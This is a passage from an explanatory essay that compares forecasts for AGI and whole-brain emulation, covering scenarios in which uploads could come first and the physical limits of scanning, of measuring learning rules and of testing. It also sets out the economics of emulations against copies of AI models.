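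Forecast dates for emulation are later than those for AGI. Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation is the late 2040s, and the neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of?* put the first emulation of an individual at around 2125. Only the latest AGI forecasts overlap with the most optimistic emulation forecasts. The neuroscientists gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2075, so on their estimate it would be unlikely by then even if AGI never came.

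#### How uploads could still come first

The simplest way for uploads to come first would be a long delay to AGI. The AI Futures dates are based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. By November 2026 several leading companies had backed a voluntary slowdown, though The Indian Express notes that Donald Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia opposed it. A pause of a year or two would not change the order. For uploads to come first, the pause would have to last decades, and brain research would need far more money.

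Even without a pause, progress toward AGI could also stall if continual learning or something like it turns out to be very hard. Emulation researchers could then build a system with human-level ability by copying a brain they didn't fully understand. For emulation to come first, the copy would have to work before anyone extracted a principle from it that could be used to build AGI, whereas Bostrom expected the principle to come first.

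The answer also depends on how emulation and AGI are defined. An emulation that can't form lasting memories would come sooner than a full upload, and AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would come later than AI that only speeds up research. Someone could therefore claim that emulation came first by comparing the easier kind of emulation with the stricter definition of AGI. None of these ways for emulation to come first depends on new computer hardware, and needing such hardware could only delay uploads.

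### What AGI would change

If AGI comes first, it will help with emulation. AI systems could trace neurons and correct tracing mistakes with almost no human help, continuing what PATHFINDER has begun. They could also design chips, write better simulators and choose the most informative experiments, but they couldn't make chemicals soak into tissue much faster.

A rough estimate from 2026 is that the first human emulation would come a year or more after AGI, with six months as a very optimistic minimum. The estimate assumes superintelligent AI, well beyond human ability, and about $10 billion of equipment. The six-month figure also assumes that everything works the first time. The steps must happen in order because researchers need to know the rules by which neurons change before they can test an emulated mouse, and they need a successful mouse emulation before they risk a human brain.

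Scanning shows how hard the physical limits are. For expansion microscopy, technicians would cut a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each. Each block takes four or five days to prepare, mostly waiting for gels to set and chemicals to spread. The best current method images about 1.3 cubic millimetres per microscope per year, so imaging a whole brain within a year would take some 900,000 microscopes. Microscopes that work 56 times faster exist, but their resolution is too low. Nobody has yet built a microscope with both that speed and the resolution of the best current method, but 16,000 of them could image a brain in a year, or 64,000 in three months.

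The learning rules may take longer. To measure them directly, researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to see what had changed. The neurons need one to three months to mature, and even a very intelligent AI could not eliminate that wait. Researchers could instead simulate the chemistry of a synapse molecule by molecule, but at present each simulated measurement would take roughly 10,000 to a million hours on one H100. A million measurements would therefore take 100,000 H100s between 11 and 1,100 years. The six-month estimate depends on AI finding far better methods for this.

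Testing also takes as long as the biology being studied. Finding out how a mouse's behaviour changes over a month of learning means watching a mouse for a month. A missing molecular label could make a whole human scan useless, and nobody could scan the same brain again. A careful team might therefore insist on testing with monkeys first. For similar reasons, Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. A year therefore looks more like a lower limit than a forecast, and an AGI that only matched human professionals would probably need much longer.

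A need for new hardware would matter more in this fast scenario than it does today. If AI cut scanning and modelling to a year or two, a new chip that took three years would delay the first emulation, unless conventional machines could run it. AI could shorten the design work, but factories would still need months to make the chips.

AGI would also remove much of the reason to build emulations. The 25,000 H100s that one emulation might need could run about 1,500 copies of a model that needs 16 GPUs. An employer who wanted scientific papers or legal advice would be unlikely to choose the emulation. Most of the remaining demand would come from neuroscientists and people who want a particular person to keep existing, and they would have to compete with AI companies for the same chips.
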